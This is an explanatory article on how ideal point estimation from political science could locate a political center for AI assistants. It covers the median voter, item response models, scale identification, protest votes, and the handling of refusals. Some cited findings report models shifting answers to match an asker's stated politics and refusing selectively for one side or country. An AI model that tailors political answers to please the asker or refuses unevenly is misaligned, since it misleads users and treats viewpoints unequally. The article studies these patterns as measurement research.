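# Locating a political center for AI assistants using ideal point estimation

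## What a political center for an AI assistant would be

Ideal point estimation is a family of statistical methods that estimate people's positions on a political scale from their votes or survey answers. A person's ideal point is the position that best accounts for their votes or answers. Political scientists have long placed legislators, judges and voters this way. Researchers now put the same bills, court cases and survey questions to the language models behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and place the models on the same scales. They hope that real people's positions will also provide a center against which to judge whether an assistant is politically neutral.

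To say that an assistant leans left is to measure a distance, and most people who report such a lean never say from what. Before Sweden's parliamentary election of 2026, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. The team sorted some 148,000 texts into positive, negative and neutral and compared them with the positions of the Swedish parties. Five of the six models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026); the exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The same year Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put three sets of political questions to six models, and under the default prompt all six leaned left. Both results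 can be true. The Swedish team measured from the parties in parliament, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured from the midpoints of two questionnaires and from the answers of Democratic and Republican survey respondents. (The tasks differed too, so the gap is not a pure effect of the reference point.)

Often the center is not based on any population's views. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a typical example, averages results from three popular political orientation tests and places chat models left of center on an economic and a social axis, where "center" is the middle of the tests' scales. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that nobody argues that the zero point of a test or the distribution of public opinion is neutral. Governments and companies still want neutrality. In July 2025 the White House required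 "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and AI companies now tune their models using neutrality tests.

### The spatial model and the median voter

The spatial model of politics gives "center" an exact meaning. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) traces the formal version of the model to the economist Duncan Black in 1948. Policies are points on a line, from left to right or from low spending to high. Every voter has an ideal point, the policy that voter likes best. Black assumed single-peaked preferences, which means that of two policies on the same side of the ideal point, the voter prefers the nearer one. This assumption doesn't determine how the voter compares policies on opposite sides of the ideal point. Under the stronger assumption of Euclidean preferences, the voter always prefers whichever policy is nearer, even when the two are on opposite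 sides.

Black's median voter theorem needs only the weaker assumption. If an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences over points on one line, the median voter's ideal point beats every other point in a head-to-head majority vote.

If five voters have ideal points at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, a majority prefers the median, 4, to any rival. The voters at 1, 2 and 4 prefer it to any point on its right, such as 6, and the voters at 4, 7 and 9 prefer it to any point on its left. With an even number of voters, no rival can beat any point between the two middle ideal points, so there is usually no single winner. The result does not extend to contests over more than one dimension, as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice*.

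Black's theorem establishes what majority rule would choose, but not that the choice is fair or correct. It also doesn't specify who the voters are, and a committee, a parliament and a country can each have a different median.

A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 does connect the median to neutrality, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that majority rule is the only way of deciding between two alternatives that handles every combination of votes, counts all voters equally, treats both alternatives equally and responds positively when voters change their minds. "Neutrality" is the technical name for treating the alternatives equally, which means that if everybody switched sides, the result would switch too. Together, May's and Black's theorems imply that a procedure that treats policies equally selects the median ideal point. But this neutrality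 is a property of the procedure, and the policy it selects still has people on both sides who wanted something else. An assistant that answers a question is also not holding a vote, so the argument needs the further premise, which no theorem supplies, that an assistant should express whatever a fair vote would pick.

The median also has the smallest total distance to the five voters, and it is less sensitive to extreme positions than the mean. If the voter at 9 moved to 20, the mean of the five ideal points would rise from 4.6 to 6.8, while the median would stay at 4. Whether this stability is desirable depends on taste. A few extremists cannot pull the median toward themselves, but for the same reason the median does not reflect how far away the people on either side are.

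Black derived votes from ideal points. In estimation, a researcher does the reverse, starting with a table of votes and looking for the ideal points that best account for them.

### Middle position, no position, even treatment

A position in the middle of the line is only one thing people mean by "neutral". Suppose a user asks whether the top rate of income tax should rise. An assistant can take a middle position, such as supporting a small rise. It can take no position, by declining to answer or by explaining how tax brackets work. Or it can treat both sides evenly, by making the case for and against a rise with equal care.

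*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are a political position too. That seems right, and it means that choosing the median is taking a political position, though it can be a defensible one.

Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favors the stronger side. They distinguish refusal from avoidance, and their example of avoidance is a model that is asked what share of the budget schools should get and replies that schools serve students between 5 and 18.

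Researchers can test even treatment with matched pairs of prompts. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 5,600 pairs about legally equivalent actions by different countries. Every model treated countries in tension or open conflict less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones, partly because it refused, or disputed the premise, more readily for one country than for the other. Selective refusal is therefore a form of uneven treatment. Some definitions deliberately combine even treatment with not taking a side. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, had models rate articles against eight conditions. These include presenting all significant viewpoints fairly and not taking sides, but none requires holding a middle position.

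Ideal point methods measure only the middle position, because they need a yes or no on each bill, court case or survey question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters, and its Supreme Court chart leaves out any model that answered "Neither" on more than half the cases. Such a scale can't place a model that stays out of politics, at the center or anywhere else. A one-word "support" or "oppose" also doesn't show how fairly the model would write an essay for either side.

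*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured position and even-handedness separately and found different patterns. Eleven models wrote a total of about 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the passages for and against, then located the neutral point, which is where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. The prompting language explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral point as the choice of model did. In a separate analysis, they graded 14.5% of the pro and con pairs as asymmetric. These asymmetries were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and ran in the same direction for all models. The neutral point is not an ideal point, because the measurement doesn't include a human population. But the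 results suggest that an assistant could still write a weaker essay for one side after its developer had moved it to the middle.

Even a middle score is ambiguous, because a person can get one by holding moderate opinions, no opinions, or strong opinions that cancel out. Political scientists dispute which is most common among American voters. Aldahoul and colleagues favor the last explanation for models. Mistral Large, for instance, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing, so a user who asked only about policing would not have found it moderate. This explanation fits their survey data better than their data on bills and court cases. On the survey questions, the average model answered about as consistently as a strong partisan. On bills and court cases, where the text rarely makes the conservative side obvious, the models' votes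 scattered between the parties, and scattered votes can look like moderation.

### Bias without a baseline

Statisticians use "bias" to mean the difference between an estimate and the truth. Aldahoul and colleagues observe that in studies of AI, "political bias" usually means a departure from neutrality. They conclude that political bias has no good definition because nobody has defined political neutrality well.

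Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, also found no clear concept of political bias in earlier work, much of which uses the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with little documentation of how its makers developed or tried out the questions. They added statements from the World Values Survey, an established academic survey, and built a measure of their own. For the left-wing statements, and separately for the right-wing ones, they take the share of a model's answers that agree minus the share that disagree. The total is

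$$\frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

and runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with a statement and equally with its political opposite scores zero. That is clear and easy to repeat, but zero now means equal agreement with whatever left-wing and right-wing statements are in the set. Add ten harsh right-wing statements that nearly everybody rejects, and a model that rejects them too will score further left, though nothing about the model has changed. Ideal point methods can do better here, because they use people's answers to estimate where each item sits on the scale.

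Ideal point estimates cannot show whether a political lean is a fault. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the objectives developers train into assistants are not ideologically neutral, and that their normative assumptions correlate strongly with left-leaning or liberal principles. If so, anyone who calls the resulting lean a defect is assuming that some political center should take priority over those objectives, which may be right but needs an argument.

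Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" and describe behavior instead. They use "ideology" to mean a fairly stable pattern in the positions a model expresses when asked political questions repeatedly, and they make no claim about its beliefs. Political scientists treat people the same way. A roll call, a legislative vote in which each member's choice is recorded, shows how a senator voted but not what the senator thinks. Aldahoul and colleagues note that the parallel has limits. Party loyalty, reputation and the discomfort of contradicting oneself push people toward consistency but don't affect a model. A model's answers also depend heavily on the prompt. The researchers told their models to answer as a voter, a member of the House of Representatives or a Supreme Court justice, and they claim only to have found the pattern that goes with each role. "Expressed position" is a good name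 for where a model's answers place it under a stated prompt.

That is enough for measurement, but a developer who wants to move an assistant toward the center still needs a reason for choosing that center.

### Whose center, and what would make it defensible

A political center is defined by the positions of some group, called the anchor population, which could be legislators, voters or experts. Legislators leave long public records of votes on real decisions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and de Jong, 2026) compares models with parties' votes on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. May's theorem most directly supports using voters, since it counts them all equally. The case for experts rests on their knowledge, which is a better credential for questions of fact than for questions of value. Of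 the groups that Aldahoul and colleagues use, Supreme Court justices come closest to being experts.

The choice of anchor population affects whether a model looks moderate. The models Aldahoul and colleagues tested look mostly moderate on the main partisan dimension when compared with members of Congress, but all of them fall on the Democratic side when compared with American voters. The models also answered different items in a different role in the two comparisons, so some of the contrast may come from the questions.

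The same population can have different political centers, depending on how the center is defined. In a parliament with one tight bloc of 51 members and another of 48, the median member belongs to the larger bloc, while the midpoint between the blocs may be a position that no member holds.

A defensible center must at least be reproducible, meaning that another team using the same population and items should find the same point. Ordinary survey statistics can handle this, but the assistant's distance from that point is harder to reproduce because it also depends on the prompt. When Törnberg and Schimmel added one line in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of 500 partisan survey items on which models answered more like Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. A matching line from a progressive Democrat changed the answers far less. They conclude that a model has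 a profile of responses to different askers rather than a fixed point on the scale. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) ran the Political Compass Test on eight models in 300 configurations and found that instruction phrasing, language and answer format all shifted the coordinates significantly.

Aldahoul and colleagues' results are more reassuring. When they reworded or removed the instruction to answer as a voter, agreement with the original answers averaged about 0.7, where 1 is identical and 0 is chance. They call the positions essentially invariant to the wording, which overstates a figure of 0.7. Their findings are compatible with those of Törnberg and Schimmel, who varied the asker rather than the instructions. A usable protocol has to fix both the instructions and the asker.

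People who disagree about politics must also be able to accept the center, for reasons they would endorse before knowing where it places the assistant. Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality maintains legitimacy and trust on both sides. Fisher and colleagues list respect for people's autonomy, doubt about which view is best, and the example of other institutions that serve the public as reasons for it. None of these is specifically a reason to choose the middle. If the aim is to leave users free to decide, treating views evenly serves it better than expressing a moderate opinion. The case for the middle is stronger where an assistant cannot avoid leaning somewhere, and Fisher and colleagues think some position-taking is unavoidable on every political topic. They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. A scale with an agreed center would at least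 allow the degree to be measured, but people would also have to agree on which population defines that center, and a Swede has no obvious reason to accept the American median.

Finally, a definition of the center has to keep working when the items, the number of dimensions or the date changes. Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5, compared with the World Values Survey. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models that look moderate on one dimension compared with members of Congress look more liberal than most Democratic members on a second, which political scientists usually interpret as civil rights and social justice. They tie their estimates to particular model versions because developers keep changing the models. Electorates and parliaments change too, and a center that follows public opinion may be exactly what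 people want. But somebody has to decide in advance when to refit the scale and whose answers to use, or a developer could pick whichever year makes an assistant look moderate.

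## How votes become positions on a scale

Estimation starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, meaning one bill, court case, referendum or survey question. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, print a small sample from the US Senate of 2005–2006. With its rows and columns sorted by the number of yes votes, it looks like this:

| Senator | H.R. 5631 | H.R. 5682 | H.R. 6061 | S. 3930 | S. 3711 |
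|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy (D) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Sarbanes (D) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Snowe (R) | yes | yes | yes | (blank) | no |
| Stabenow (D) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| McCain (R) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| McConnell (R) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Every senator in the table supported the first bill. Each of the other bills splits the senators at one place in the order, with the no votes above and the yes votes below, so an analyst can line the senators up without knowing what any of the bills was about. But the analyst can't separate Stabenow, a Democrat, from two Republicans, because none of the five bills divided the three. The analyst also needs outside knowledge, such as the party labels, to tell which end is the left.

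With hundreds of members and bills, no ordering gives a perfect staircase, because some members vote differently from what their place in the order predicts. Researchers therefore model the probability that a member votes yes on a given bill.

### The item response formula

The usual model gives each person one number and each item two:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(x-c)}}$$

Here x is the person's ideal point, and the cutpoint c is the position at which yes and no are equally likely. The discrimination b measures how sharply the item separates people on either side of the cutpoint. Psychometricians use the same formula for exams, where x is a student's ability and a harder question has a higher c.

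If an item has b = 2 and c = 0.5, a member at −0.9 is 1.4 to the left of the cutpoint, so the exponent is 2.8 and the probability of a yes is 1/(1 + e^2.8), or 0.06. A member at 0.8 is slightly to the right of the cutpoint and votes yes with probability 0.65. If b were only 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.33 and 0.54, and a yes would be weak evidence of which member cast it. When b is negative, members further to the left are more likely to vote yes.

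The formula follows from the spatial model of politics. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, give the derivation. Suppose that a yes leads to a policy at position Y and a no leads to a policy at N. A member dislikes each policy by the square of its distance from x, plus a random amount for everything else that affects the vote. Leaving the random part aside, a yes is better than a no by

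$$-(x-Y)^2+(x-N)^2 = 2(Y-N)\left(x-\frac{Y+N}{2}\right)$$

The cutpoint is therefore the midpoint between the two policies. The discrimination is 2(Y − N)/σ, where σ is the size of the random part. The logistic curve comes from assuming that the random part follows a Gumbel distribution. Normal errors give a very similar S-shaped curve, the probit, and Gerrish and Blei report that the choice between the two makes little difference for legislatures.

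The item above fits a choice between policies at 0 and 1 with σ = 1 and a choice between policies at −0.5 and 1.5 with σ = 2 equally well. Votes of this kind locate the cutpoint between two policies but not the policies themselves, so a cutpoint near the center doesn't mean that the bill was moderate.

The analyst knows only the votes, and has to find values of x, b and c that make those votes probable. For example, if five members are at −1.2, −0.9, −0.2, 0.8 and 1.5, and the first three vote no on the item while the other two vote yes, the model gives that pattern a probability of 0.42. If the member at −1.2 also votes yes, the probability is thirty times lower, at 0.014. A fitting program can raise it partway back by moving that member to the right. The program makes such adjustments for all members and all items at once. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis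 of Roll Call Data*, count 1,168 unknowns for 100 senators and 534 roll calls, with one for each senator and two for each roll call.

### Why zero means nothing by itself

If the analyst adds 1 to every ideal point and every cutpoint, the member at 0.8 moves to 1.8 and the cutpoint moves to 1.5. The difference is still 0.3, so the probability of a yes is still 0.65. Every other probability in the table also stays the same, because only the difference x − c enters the formula. The two versions therefore fit any set of votes equally well. The probabilities also stay the same if the analyst doubles every x and c and halves every b, or reverses the sign of all three.

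Statisticians call this an identification problem. Clinton and colleagues compare it to temperature, which nobody can state as a number before agreeing on Fahrenheit or centigrade. An analyst needs two conventions to fix the location and unit of a one-dimensional scale. One way is to assign positions to two known members. Clinton and colleagues give the example of placing Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, at −1 and Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, at +1, which also sets the direction. The other way is to require that the members' ideal points have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. That leaves left and right interchangeable, so the analyst adds another rule, such as giving the most conservative members positive numbers.

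The five members above already have mean 0 and a standard deviation close to 1. If another analyst instead fixes the second member at −1 and the fourth at +1, the old zero becomes 0.06 and the middle member moves from −0.2 to −0.18. The order of the members and the ratio of any two distances between them stay the same, but everything else about the numbers depends on the convention.

An assistant's score of 0 can't be interpreted without knowing how the scale was fixed. On a scale fixed by mean and standard deviation, 0 is the average member's position, and on the Kennedy–Helms scale it is halfway between the two senators. Neither convention was meant to define neutrality. Scales fitted separately to two groups or two years each have their own zero, so the same number on both may not represent the same position.

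### Five members, three centers

After fixing the scale, the analyst still has to choose a center. Suppose the members at −1.2, −0.9 and −0.2 belong to one party and those at 0.8 and 1.5 belong to the other.

- The mean of all five members is 0.
- Their median is −0.2, the position of the third member.
- The party medians are −0.9 and 1.15, and the midpoint between them is 0.125.

An assistant at 0 would be at the mean of this small parliament, to the right of its median member, and to the left of the midpoint between its parties. The same estimate could therefore be correctly reported as centrist, right-leaning, or left-leaning, depending on which of these points is treated as the center.

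The choice of center changes the more likely answer only on items whose cutpoint falls between the candidate centers, though in a polarized legislature that gap can be wide. On an item with its cutpoint at 0.5, a person at any of the three centers would probably vote no. If the cutpoint is instead −0.1 and b is still 2, the probability of a yes is 0.45 at the median, 0.55 at the mean and 0.61 at the midpoint.

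The midpoint gives a party with two members the same influence as a party with three, which suits someone who thinks of neutrality as standing between two sides. The mean is sensitive to extreme positions, a particular drawback here because estimation methods are least reliable for those positions.

### NOMINATE, Bayesian models and principal components

Political scientists mostly use three families of methods. NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the early 1980s, produces the best-known scores for members of Congress. Bayesian item response models use the formula above or its probit version. Principal component analysis is a general statistical technique for summarizing a table in a few dimensions.

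| | NOMINATE | Bayesian item response | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much members value policies | bell-shaped curve around the ideal point | falls with squared distance | no explicit voting theory |
| Link from position to vote | S-shaped | S-shaped | straight line |
| Usual way to fix the scale | all positions between −1 and 1 | two pinned members, or mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | arbitrary unit and direction |
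| Output | one best estimate per member and item | a distribution of plausible values for every member and item | one score per member |
| Uncertainty | simulated by refitting | part of the output | none |

The bell-shaped curve changes the predicted votes of members far from both policies. For example, a member at −3 might choose between a policy at 0 and one at 1, where a yes vote supports the policy at 1. Under squared distance, the policy at 1 is so much worse for this member that a yes is almost impossible. Under a bell-shaped curve, both policies lie in the flat tail, so the member hardly cares which one passes and the vote can be close to a coin toss. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* that researchers typically assume the shape of this curve rather than estimate it.

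Principal component analysis requires much less theory. The analyst computes the correlation between each pair of members' voting records, then finds the single set of scores that best accounts for these correlations. This takes little computing power, and the other two methods often use the results as starting values.

NOMINATE, the Bayesian model and principal components give similar positions for members of a large legislature with clear parties. Clinton and colleagues applied all three to the House of Representatives of 1999–2000. The Bayesian fit used 444,326 individual votes by 440 members, and its positions correlated with NOMINATE's at 0.996. Principal components separated the members at the extremes less well. The Bayesian model separated far-left Democrats better than NOMINATE did, because NOMINATE discards very lopsided votes and the Bayesian model kept all but the unanimous ones.

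With fewer votes, the assumptions matter more. A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the votes. In *To Simulate or NOMINATE?*, Clinton and Jackman (2009) tested how much the prior matters, using the 99 Senate votes from which the magazine *National Journal* ranked Barack Obama the most liberal senator of 2007. Obama was campaigning for president and had missed a third of those votes. As they loosened the prior on the bills, his estimated position moved from −1.37 to −1.84, and the probability that he was the most liberal senator rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Bernie Sanders was more likely to be the most liberal under every prior they tried. John McCain had missed even more votes than Obama, but his rank hardly changed because he was not at an extreme.

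NOMINATE also gave poor estimates from the same votes. It put fifteen senators at the limits of its scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Eight of them, including Obama, tied at −1. Debbie Stabenow's position was −0.91 with a standard error of 1.01, about half the width of the scale.

That standard error came from a parametric bootstrap, the approach Lewis and Poole proposed for NOMINATE. The analyst uses the fitted probabilities to simulate new tables of votes, refits the model to each, and measures how much a member's position varies across the refits. Refitting is slow, and Seo and colleagues have a faster calculation that closely matched the bootstrap on data from the 112th Congress. However, it relies on an approximation that ignores some of the dependence among the unknowns.

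A Bayesian model yields thousands of plausible sets of positions, and the analyst can compute a center from each one. Clinton and colleagues ranked the senators of 1999–2000 in each set and recorded who came 50th. It was Susan Collins in 98% of the sets. Twenty-two senators were candidates for 33rd, the rank that matters for overriding a veto. None had a probability above 0.12, but the 33rd senator's position on the scale was quite certain. An analyst who uses a median as a reference point needs to know its position, but not who holds it.

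Clinton and Jackman conclude that the choice of prior hardly affects medians, as long as enough items have cutpoints in the middle of the scale. If so, the choice between the median and the midpoint will usually matter more than the choice of software. The estimate of the assistant's own position is less secure, because an assistant that has answered sixty-odd questions, nearly all on one side, is in much the same situation as Obama in 2007.

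### When the two extremes vote together

All of these methods assume that each item has one dividing line, with the likely yes votes on one side and the likely no votes on the other. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, in *Ends Against the Middle*, describe cases where this is false. Liberal and conservative justices may dissent from the same decision for contradictory reasons. Two survey respondents may reject a statement for opposite reasons, and legislators from both ends may vote against a moderate bill. The table of votes records the same "no" for both ends, and a one-word answer from an AI assistant is just as ambiguous.

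NOMINATE ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of House Democrats in 2019–2020, even though she belongs to "the Squad", a group of representatives on the left of the party. Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, attributes this to a small number of votes. On roll call 48, she was the only Democrat to vote no, as did all but ten of the voting Republicans, so her vote moved her estimated position toward theirs. *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* (Lewis, 2026) explains that votes on border funding later moved three other members of the group toward the middle too.

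A small share of such votes can move a member's estimated position a long way. If a left-wing member votes no on 100 items identical to the one worked above, with b = 2 and c = 0.5, her best-fitting position is infinitely far to the left, and only a prior or a limit on the scale keeps it finite. One yes among the 100 votes brings her to −1.80. Ten bring her to −0.60, and twenty to −0.19, next to the median of the five members. The model cannot record that she cast those votes because the bills were too weak for her.

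Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis built a model that accounts for protest votes, which they define as votes by majority-party members against legislation they would otherwise support. They applied it to the House from 1889 to 2022. Protest votes made up only about 1% to 3% of the total, according to UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*, but accounting for them changed individual members' estimated positions considerably.

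A different correction comes from Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*. Their robust model adds a shift s for each combination of member and item:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\big(b(x-c)+s\big)$$

where Φ is the probit curve. With a free choice of s, the model could explain any vote whatsoever, so the method charges a fixed penalty for every shift that isn't zero. The shift stays at zero unless the gap between a member's vote and the prediction exceeds a threshold. Beyond the threshold, s absorbs the whole gap and the vote no longer pulls on the member's ideal point. The fixed penalty is important here. When the researchers tried a penalty that grows with the size of the shift, the method kept the shifts too small and the bias remained.

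One test simulated votes by 395 legislators on 1,455 bills, then reversed up to 80 votes for each of four far-left members. With 80 reversed votes, the standard model placed these members more than 0.6 too far to the right, while the robust model was never off by more than 0.2. On actual House votes from 2019–2020, switching from the standard model to the robust one moved Ocasio-Cortez from the 47.5th percentile, counting from the most liberal member, to about the 3rd. It moved Thomas Massie, on the right, from the 75.5th to the 98.9th.

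These results show that the correction works if the odd votes are protests, but it is harder to establish that they are. The researchers checked the model against 13 roll calls that Lewis had listed as likely protests by the Squad, and it flagged nine. On the other four, so many other members had also voted unexpectedly that the Squad's votes did not stand out. So the model detects votes that fit badly with the overall order, which is not quite the same as detecting a motive. Gerrish and Blei explained a similar misfit differently. Their standard model fitted 98% of House votes in 2009–2010 but only 80% of those of Ron Paul, a Republican who consistently opposed American involvement in foreign wars, and it gave him a muted position. If such votes express a sincere view on one issue, discounting them removes real information about the member.

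The dispute matters less for locating a center than it might seem. In the Congresses that the robust model's developers examined, from the 112th to the 118th, the correction barely moved the median of the whole House, while the distance between the party medians changed by 1.6% to 4.2%. They attribute the stable median to members' strategy of casting protest votes when the outcome is safe. That is doubtful as a general rule, because one of their own examples is a security funding bill that passed by 213 to 212 in May 2021. A simpler explanation is that Ocasio-Cortez was to the left of the House median even at the 47.5th percentile, so moving her further left doesn't change who is in the middle.

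The same thing happens in the five-member example if protest votes make the member at −1.2 appear to be at −0.5. The median stays at −0.2, but the mean rises from 0 to 0.14. The midpoint between the party medians rises from 0.125 to 0.325, because one misplaced member can change the median of a party of three. Real parties are larger, so their medians move less. But an assistant is a single row in the table, and a few misinterpreted votes can shift its position as far as such votes shifted Ocasio-Cortez's.

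## Choosing the questions and scoring the assistant's answers

Legislators vote whether or not anyone studies them, but researchers have to run an experiment to fill in an assistant's row in the table. They choose the items, the wording of the prompt, the answer options and the number of repetitions. They then decide how to handle refusals and how to fit the answers into the scale. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists earlier studies in which a model's measured position changed with the phrasing, the answer format, the order of the options, the persona, the user's identity or the model version.

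### Items that can locate an assistant

An item is usable only if the anchor population has answered it and its text gives the assistant enough context to answer. Aldahoul and colleagues left out committee and procedural votes in Congress because they found it too hard to give a model the context it needed to vote consistently.

Usable items still differ in how much they reveal. Under the item response formula, the information an item gives about someone's position is

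$$b^2\,p(1-p)$$

where p is that person's probability of a yes. The standard error of the estimated position is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An item with b = 2 contributes 1.00 if its cutpoint is exactly at the assistant's position, but only 0.18 if its cutpoint is 1.5 away. So 46 such items at the assistant's position would give a standard error of 0.15, and 46 items 1.5 away would give 0.35. If the assistant's answers are never in doubt, a researcher learns which side it is on but not how far.

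The direction of the wording matters too, because some models favor one answer whatever the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models were biased toward answering "no" in English, even where "no" meant agreement. People, by contrast, tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. Suppose that "yes" is the liberal answer to 30 of 40 questions and the conservative answer to the other 10. A model that always says no gives 30 conservative answers and 10 liberal ones, for an average of 0.5 on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). With 20 questions worded each way, its average would be 0. Some papers, including *Framing the Narrative* (2026), recode answers so that high numbers always mean the same political side. Recoding is necessary to compute a score, but it doesn't remove the bias.

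The Political Compass Test is unbalanced in this way. *Navigating the digital spectrum* worked out the test's secret scoring by submitting 372 random answer sheets to its website. Of the 43 statements that affect the social axis, agreeing with 31 moves a respondent toward one end, and agreeing with the other 12 moves them toward the opposite end. One of the test's 62 statements affects neither axis.

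### Role and wording

The agreement of about 0.7 that Aldahoul and colleagues found when they changed their voter prompt comes from 92 survey questions. They put these to the models again with three rewordings, with no role, and with an instruction to answer "as an LLM". For each variation they computed Cohen's kappa, which compares the share of identical answers, p_o, with the share that chance would produce, p_e:

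$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

They counted a refusal as a third kind of answer, so a model that stopped answering lost agreement.

| Prompt | Average kappa, 33 models that kept answering | Average kappa, all models | Items with a clear answer, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter role, reworded | 0.77 | 0.67 | 87% |
| No role | 0.72 | 0.62 | 81% |
| "As an LLM" | 0.62 | 0.53 | 74% |

The researchers conclude that the positions are robust, based on the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the items under every prompt. This selection favors stability because it leaves out the models that changed most. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave a clear answer to 77% of items under the reworded voter prompts, 36% when given no role, and 15% when given the role of an LLM.

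A model's average position can also shift between prompts when kappa is 0.7. If a model supports half of the 92 proposals under both prompts, chance agreement is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.7 means that about 14 answers changed. If seven of them moved left and seven moved right, the average would stay the same. If all 14 moved left, it would fall by 0.30 on the scale from −1 to 1. Kappa can't distinguish these cases, so a study of an assistant's position should report the position under each prompt as well as the agreement between prompts.

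It isn't obvious which role gives the right measurement. Asking a model to play a voter gets more answers, but the result describes how it plays a voter. Telling it to answer as an LLM is probably closest to what users encounter, but gives ideal point methods the fewest answers to use.

### Answer options, order and repetition

A model's answers can depend on whether "support" or "oppose" is listed first. The clearest case is the base version of Mistral Nemo, the model before its final training as an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues report that on every item, it chose whichever option came first.

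Larger models trained as assistants are usually less sensitive to the order of the answer options. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, reversed that order, and the models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 when they had to pick an option and 0.73 when they could answer freely. The average score changed by only 0.03. But *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found shifts of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 in systems built on Phi-3-mini, a small model. The researchers therefore reversed the order in half of their samples, which is easy and worth doing with any model.

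Even a sensible pair of options may measure a model's views poorly. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) cites evidence that models answer differently when a researcher asks the same question without offering options. One compromise is to let the model answer freely and then ask it which option matches its answer. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, this procedure moved scores by about 0.7 points on each axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, although the uncertainty intervals included zero. When Qwen models also reasoned before answering, their scores differed from the multiple-choice ones by 1.9 points on the economic axis and 1.5 on the social axis. These figures are rough because only 12 prompt versions per model allowed an exact comparison.

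Repeating a prompt at temperature zero reveals little about how strongly a model favors its answer. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Aldahoul and colleagues set it to zero and found a median agreement above 0.95 when they repeated identical prompts. But at that setting, a model that gives "support" a probability of 0.55 will answer "support" every time, as will a model that gives it 0.99. If a small change of wording lowers 0.55 to 0.45, the answer will change in every repetition.

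*Navigating the digital spectrum* avoids this by reading the probability of each option directly from the model and by varying the prompt. If C is a model's score and s is a version of the prompt, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(C) = E_s[\text{Var}(C \mid s)] + \text{Var}_s(E[C \mid s])$$

The left-hand part is the model's uncertainty under a given prompt, and the right-hand part is the movement between prompts. For the larger models, lowering the temperature reduced the uncertainty under each prompt but increased the movement between prompts, so the total stayed about the same. Using ten versions of a prompt is therefore more useful than repeating one version ten times. Language is one of the things to vary, since it often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

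### What to do with refusals

Suppose an assistant gives liberal answers, scored −1, to four of ten items and refuses the other six. If the researcher scores each refusal as 0, the average is −0.4 and the assistant looks mildly liberal. If the researcher drops the refusals, the same responses average −1.0, the most liberal score possible.

Scoring refusals as 0 treats them as moderate opinions. Dropping them assumes that the assistant would have answered the six items it refused the same way it answered the other four. If it would have given conservative answers to all six, its average would be +0.2. Without further evidence, a researcher can conclude only that the average is between −1.0 and +0.2. That range is too wide to show whether the assistant is left of center, but it doesn't depend on guessing the missing answers, and it narrows as the assistant answers more items.

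Refusals are often related to politics, so dropping them can leave an unrepresentative set of items. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models how favorably Americans viewed the candidates in the 2024 presidential election, and Claude 3 Haiku refused to answer for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. The paper warns that the models willing to answer may also be unrepresentative, so an average over models can be biased in the same way as an average over items.

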